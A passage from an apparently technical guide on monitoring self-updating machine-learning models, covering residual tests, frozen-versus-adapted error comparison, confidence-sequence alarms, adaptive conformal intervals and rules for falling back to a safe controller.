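The count of two for CoRE is uncertain, because the paper's detailed results list an average improvement in all 18 combinations. The severity figures are small next to CoRE's average squared error of 0.275. Still, TAFAS did harm almost as often as it helped, which its small average gain does not show.

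Some of these bad batches occur by chance. In the example with a frozen model that predicts 0.5 too low, the adapted model is exactly right, but noise puts the frozen model closer on 40% of single readings. The frozen model also does better on 11% of batches of 25 readings and on fewer than 1% of batches of 100. A rate of harmful batches therefore means little without the batch size, and an operator who undoes every update that does worse on one batch will undo many good ones.

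### Structure in the errors

If a model describes its world correctly, nothing known at the time of a one-step prediction should help to predict its error. The Ljung–Box test, published in 1978, checks whether past errors do. With n errors, let r(k) be the correlation between errors k steps apart, and compute

Q = n(n + 2) Σ r(k)² / (n − k), summing k from 1 to m

A large Q is evidence that the errors are correlated. With m = 1, 200 errors and a correlation of 0.2 between neighbouring errors, Q is 8.1. Independent errors would give a larger Q less than 1% of the time.

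The Ljung–Box test can miss patterns in the errors that don't depend on the order of the data. For example, when the line y = x − 1/6 is fitted to y = x² on inputs from 0 to 1, the errors are +0.17 at both ends and −0.08 in the middle. If the inputs arrive in random order, the errors do too, and the test finds no pattern. A plot of the errors against x shows the curve. Operators should therefore check errors against every input they record, including those the model doesn't use, such as the time of day or the site.

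A model can pass such checks and still be wrong. Ljung's poor model of a rotating body passed the standard ones, and the seller at 2.50 would pass too.

The frozen model's errors can also be used to detect that the world has changed. Once a system has adapted to a change, its own errors look normal again, so a detector monitoring them may miss the change. Han and colleagues introduced a sustained change into 45 runs. Within 960 steps, a detector monitoring the frozen model's errors raised an alarm in 28 of them. The same detector raised no alarms when monitoring the adapted model's errors, or when monitoring the frozen model's errors in 45 runs without the change. An operator who wants to know whether the payload has shifted or the patients have changed should therefore monitor the frozen model's errors, even if the adapted model is making the decisions.

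### Conditions that are not occurring now

A stored set of tests shows what the adapted model has learned beyond its present data. The drone with the constant correction, for example, would pass any test on hover data but fail at any other thrust. The tests should include the training conditions, earlier deployment conditions, and conditions that designers held constant in training. For a drone, most of these have to come from a simulator or a test site.

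Each test needs two runs on a copy of the system: one with updates off, to measure the error at the moment conditions change, and one with updates on, to measure how long the system takes to recover and whether it stays stable. The tests should also include a return to normal conditions, since the standard adaptive controller that coped with a locked aileron became unstable when the aileron started working again.

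False feedback is another condition to test. Han and colleagues corrupted the true values that the adapter received, which didn't affect the frozen model because it doesn't learn from them. One version of the adapter ignored any error too large to be plausible. When 5% of the values were wrong, each in isolation, this version performed well except in two runs on the weather stream, which diverged. But when the feedback got stuck for a stretch of the same total length, its error rose to between 2.7 and 14.8 times its normal level on the other four streams. A test with only isolated sensor faults would have made this version look much more reliable than it was.

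### Monitors with a false-alarm guarantee

Operators want to compare models continuously, but frequent checking causes false alarms. A 95% confidence interval misses the true value 5% of the time at any single check, so if operators recalculate it every day, it will eventually miss. A confidence sequence avoids this by using a series of intervals wide enough that, with a stated probability, all of them contain the true value, no matter how often operators check.

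Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, use confidence sequences to watch a classifier that keeps updating itself. Their monitor tracks the risk, which is the average loss and here simply the error rate. If labels arrive after each prediction, it works as follows:

1. Before deployment, calculate an upper limit U on the original model's error rate from labelled data.
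2. In deployment, calculate a lower limit L on the average error rate so far of the successive adapted models.
3. Raise an alarm if L is greater than U plus a tolerance chosen in advance.

In the experiments, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 20%, of which 2.5 percentage points come from U and 17.5 from L. This guarantee holds for any kind of shift and any way of updating, but it requires the inputs to be independent of one another.

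The alarm can be slow. If the original model got 20% of 1,000 labelled images wrong, the formula that Schirmer and colleagues use puts U at about 26%. With a tolerance of five points, the average error rate has to exceed 31% before the alarm can be justified. The average also covers the whole period since deployment, so a system that errs on 20% of its first 10,000 inputs and 60% of later ones makes about 3,800 more predictions before its average reaches 31%.

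Without labels, the monitor counts uncertain predictions instead. It flags a prediction if the model's confidence in its top answer is below some threshold. By simple counting,

share wrong = share flagged − share flagged but right + share unflagged but wrong

In deployment, the monitor can measure only the share of predictions it flags. To estimate the minimum error rate, it subtracts the share of the labelled data that it flagged wrongly, and it ignores any errors it fails to flag. If it flags 45% of predictions in deployment and wrongly flagged 8% of the labelled data, its estimate is an error rate of at least 37%. This is correct if the share of predictions flagged wrongly has not risen in deployment by more than the share that are wrong but not flagged. Because updates can change how confident a model is, the monitor chooses its threshold again after every update, using the same labelled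 data.

Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor with Tent and three other methods. Under severe image noise, where the error rate was far too high, it raised an alarm within 25 steps for every method. It also raised one when a school portrait classifier was used on portraits from after its training years. It raised no alarm on unchanged photographs, or on satellite images where errors increased but stayed within the tolerance. When a large step size made Tent collapse to predicting a single class, the monitor detected that too. For methods that adapt only the last layer, confidence was a poor indicator of errors, so the monitor had to use the distance between an image's features and the nearest class instead.

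The guarantee limits how often the monitor raises false alarms, but not how often it misses a real failure. If a model becomes confidently wrong, as with the scanner that swapped light and dark, the share of flagged predictions may not change. The assumption about false flags held in nearly all the experiments with adapted models, but as Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge, an operator can check it only with labels from deployment. Even a small random sample of labelled cases is therefore a valuable addition to such a monitor.

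### When the data break the monitor's guarantee

Other monitors rely on exchangeability. A sequence is exchangeable if every ordering of its values is equally likely, as with cards from a shuffled deck. Daily temperatures are not exchangeable, because warm days tend to follow warm days.

If a model's error scores are exchangeable, the newest is equally likely to rank anywhere among those so far. Let p be the share of scores at least as large as the newest one. A monitor can start a running total at 1 and multiply it at every step by, for example,

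0.5 / √p

This factor is 5 when p is 0.01 and 0.5 when p is 1, and it averages 1 if all ranks are equally likely. By a theorem of Jean Ville, the total then has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Two scores in a row with p = 0.01 are enough to reach it.

Han and colleagues studied the use of the same forecast errors to drive both this kind of monitor and the updates. Each score covers a forecast of 96 values, and consecutive forecasts share 95 of them. One unusual value therefore raises 96 scores in a row, and the monitor counts it as a new surprise each time. They isolated this effect in 60 simulated runs of 20,000 steps, in which the model was correct and the world didn't change. The total reached 20 in two or three runs when every forecast used fresh values, as the theorem allows, but in 58 or 59 when the values overlapped.

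Learning can break exchangeability even without any overlap. In another simulation, the adapter's estimate of the noise was still converging, so its scores drifted upwards. The monitor raised an alarm in all 60 runs, compared with one to three when the estimate stayed fixed.

On the real data streams, all 135 runs without corrupted feedback produced at least one alarm. The frozen models' errors also crossed the limit in all 45 runs without an adapter, so adaptation was not the only cause. This happens because real errors are dependent over time. Scoring only every 96th forecast restores the guarantee in the simulation where the model is correct and fixed. It also reduced alarms on the real data, but no theorem covers a model that is still learning.

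Some of the harm came from the response to the alarms. An alarm made the adapter trust its current estimates less and new data more. When the adapter received all 96 values at once, this turned a brief disturbance on the weather stream into runaway errors for two of the three forecasting models. In that setup, 60 of 450 runs diverged across all the streams and kinds of false feedback. Only one diverged after the researchers removed the step in the response that quadrupled the adapter's stated uncertainty. With realistic delays in the feedback, two runs diverged with that step and three without it, so removing it made little difference.

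The classifier monitor of Schirmer and colleagues doesn't have the overlap problem, because each image gets one prediction. But its guarantee holds only if the inputs are independent, and images from a camera that films the same street all day are not. Before relying on any such guarantee, an operator should run the complete system, including updates, monitor and response, on past data in which nothing important changed, and count the alarms.

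### Prediction intervals that adjust themselves

Like a monitor, adaptive conformal prediction leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but it corrects the margin of error around them. Ordinary conformal prediction collects the sizes of a model's past errors and finds the value that 90% of them stay below. The interval is the prediction plus or minus that value, and it misses the true value about 10% of the time if the errors are exchangeable.

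Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, remove the need for exchangeability by adjusting a working error level a after every prediction:

new a = a + γ × (target miss rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the truth fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. The next interval uses the 1 − a quantile of past errors. With a target miss rate of 10% and a step of 0.01, a miss lowers the working level a by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.001. The level stays steady over time if nine hits occur for every miss. After twelve misses in a row, a level that started at 0.1 is below zero, and the rule makes the next interval infinite.

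An infinite interval can't miss, so the level can't fall much further, and by the same reasoning it can't rise far above 1. This is enough to prove that, after T predictions, the actual miss rate differs from the target by at most

(max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

where a₁ is the starting level. With the numbers above, the bound is 91/T. That is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 0.91 after 10,000. The proof assumes nothing about the data or the model. *When World Models Lie* (2026) relies on the same result for learned models that predict their surroundings wrongly.

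A model can stay as inaccurate as it was even when its intervals have the right miss rate. For inputs between 1 and 2, the line y = x − 1/6 from the earlier example needs an interval of about ±1.88 around its predictions to contain the true value 90% of the time, while the line adapted to this range needs only ±0.12. Nearly all the misses of the unadapted line's interval occur when x is above 1.9, so an operator who works mostly in that part of the range would see the intervals fail almost every time. In principle, a system could even meet the 90% target by giving an infinite interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time.

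Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of share prices and found that it kept coverage close to 90% for all 12 stocks they examined. Without the adjustment, coverage for the American mortgage company Fannie Mae fell well below 90% in the 2008 financial crisis. They used a step of 0.005 and explain that larger steps react faster but make the intervals fluctuate more. They also proved a stronger result about coverage over short periods, but it assumed that the model is not refitted over time, according to their follow-up. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), the follow-up, proves a similar result without that assumption, so it can apply to a model that is itself adapting.

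Correct coverage can improve decisions that depend on a margin of error, but it doesn't mean the model has been "corrected" in any of the three senses. If the adapted model's intervals are wider than the frozen model's at the same coverage, the updates have probably made its predictions worse.

### When to stop, reset or fall back

For each limit, the operator should write down a number, a period and an action before deployment. Someone who sets a limit after a bad week can always choose one that the system hasn't crossed. The right action depends on both models' errors.

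| Recent errors | Likely explanation | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen model normal, adapted model high | The updates did harm | Fall back to the frozen model, or reset the weights |
| Frozen model high, adapted model normal | The world changed and adaptation helps, or the feedback is false | Compare the feedback with an independent measurement; stop updating if they disagree |
| Both high | Neither model fits | Use a safe mode or hand over to a person |

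The second row is the hardest to act on because a stuck sensor and a real change both raise the frozen model's errors, and an adapter that learns from the stuck sensor appears to predict well. Han and colleagues responded to such alarms by pausing the adapter for 480 steps. In one version, the frozen model supplied the forecasts during the pause. Both versions gave more protection against false feedback but slowed adaptation to real changes.

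The fallback must also be reliable. Lee, Rantzer and Matni can let their system return to its initial controller when the system crosses a preset limit because they assume that this controller keeps it stable. That assumption may no longer hold on a damaged aircraft, so the operator should check the frozen model's recent errors before switching to it.

A softer option is to mix the two forecasts. In one version that Han and colleagues describe, the adapted model's weight is

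w = 1 / (1 + exp((C − F) / 8D²))

where C and F are the total squared errors so far of the adapted and the frozen model, and D is the largest error the frozen model made in training. If the frozen model's errors stay within D, the mixture's total squared error is never more than 5.5D² above that of the better model. But the totals never forget. If the adapted model has built up a lead of 500D² and then fails, it keeps most of the weight until it has lost nearly all of that lead. The guarantee also concerns the feedback the system receives, so false feedback can lead the mixture to the wrong model.

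Control engineers also switch between more than two models. A drone might have controllers for masses of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 kg, each with its own flight model, and use the controller whose model has recently predicted best. This can be a faster way to respond to a new load than adjusting a single estimate in small steps. Constant switching can destabilise the drone, so the system changes controllers only if another model has predicted better by a clear margin for some minimum time.

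Choosing the best-fitting model always selects one, even if every candidate is wrong. If the load swings on a cable, its pull changes through each swing, so the best-fitting mass changes too, and the drone may keep switching without ever having a suitable controller. The seller with two false hypotheses about its customers went back and forth between prices for the same reason. The system therefore also needs an absolute limit on how large a model's error can be. If the three flight models miss the measured acceleration by 2.9, 3.1 and 3.4 m/s² and the sensor is accurate to 0.1 m/s², the drone should not adopt the first model just because it came closest. It should land, if it can still do so safely with the controllers it has.
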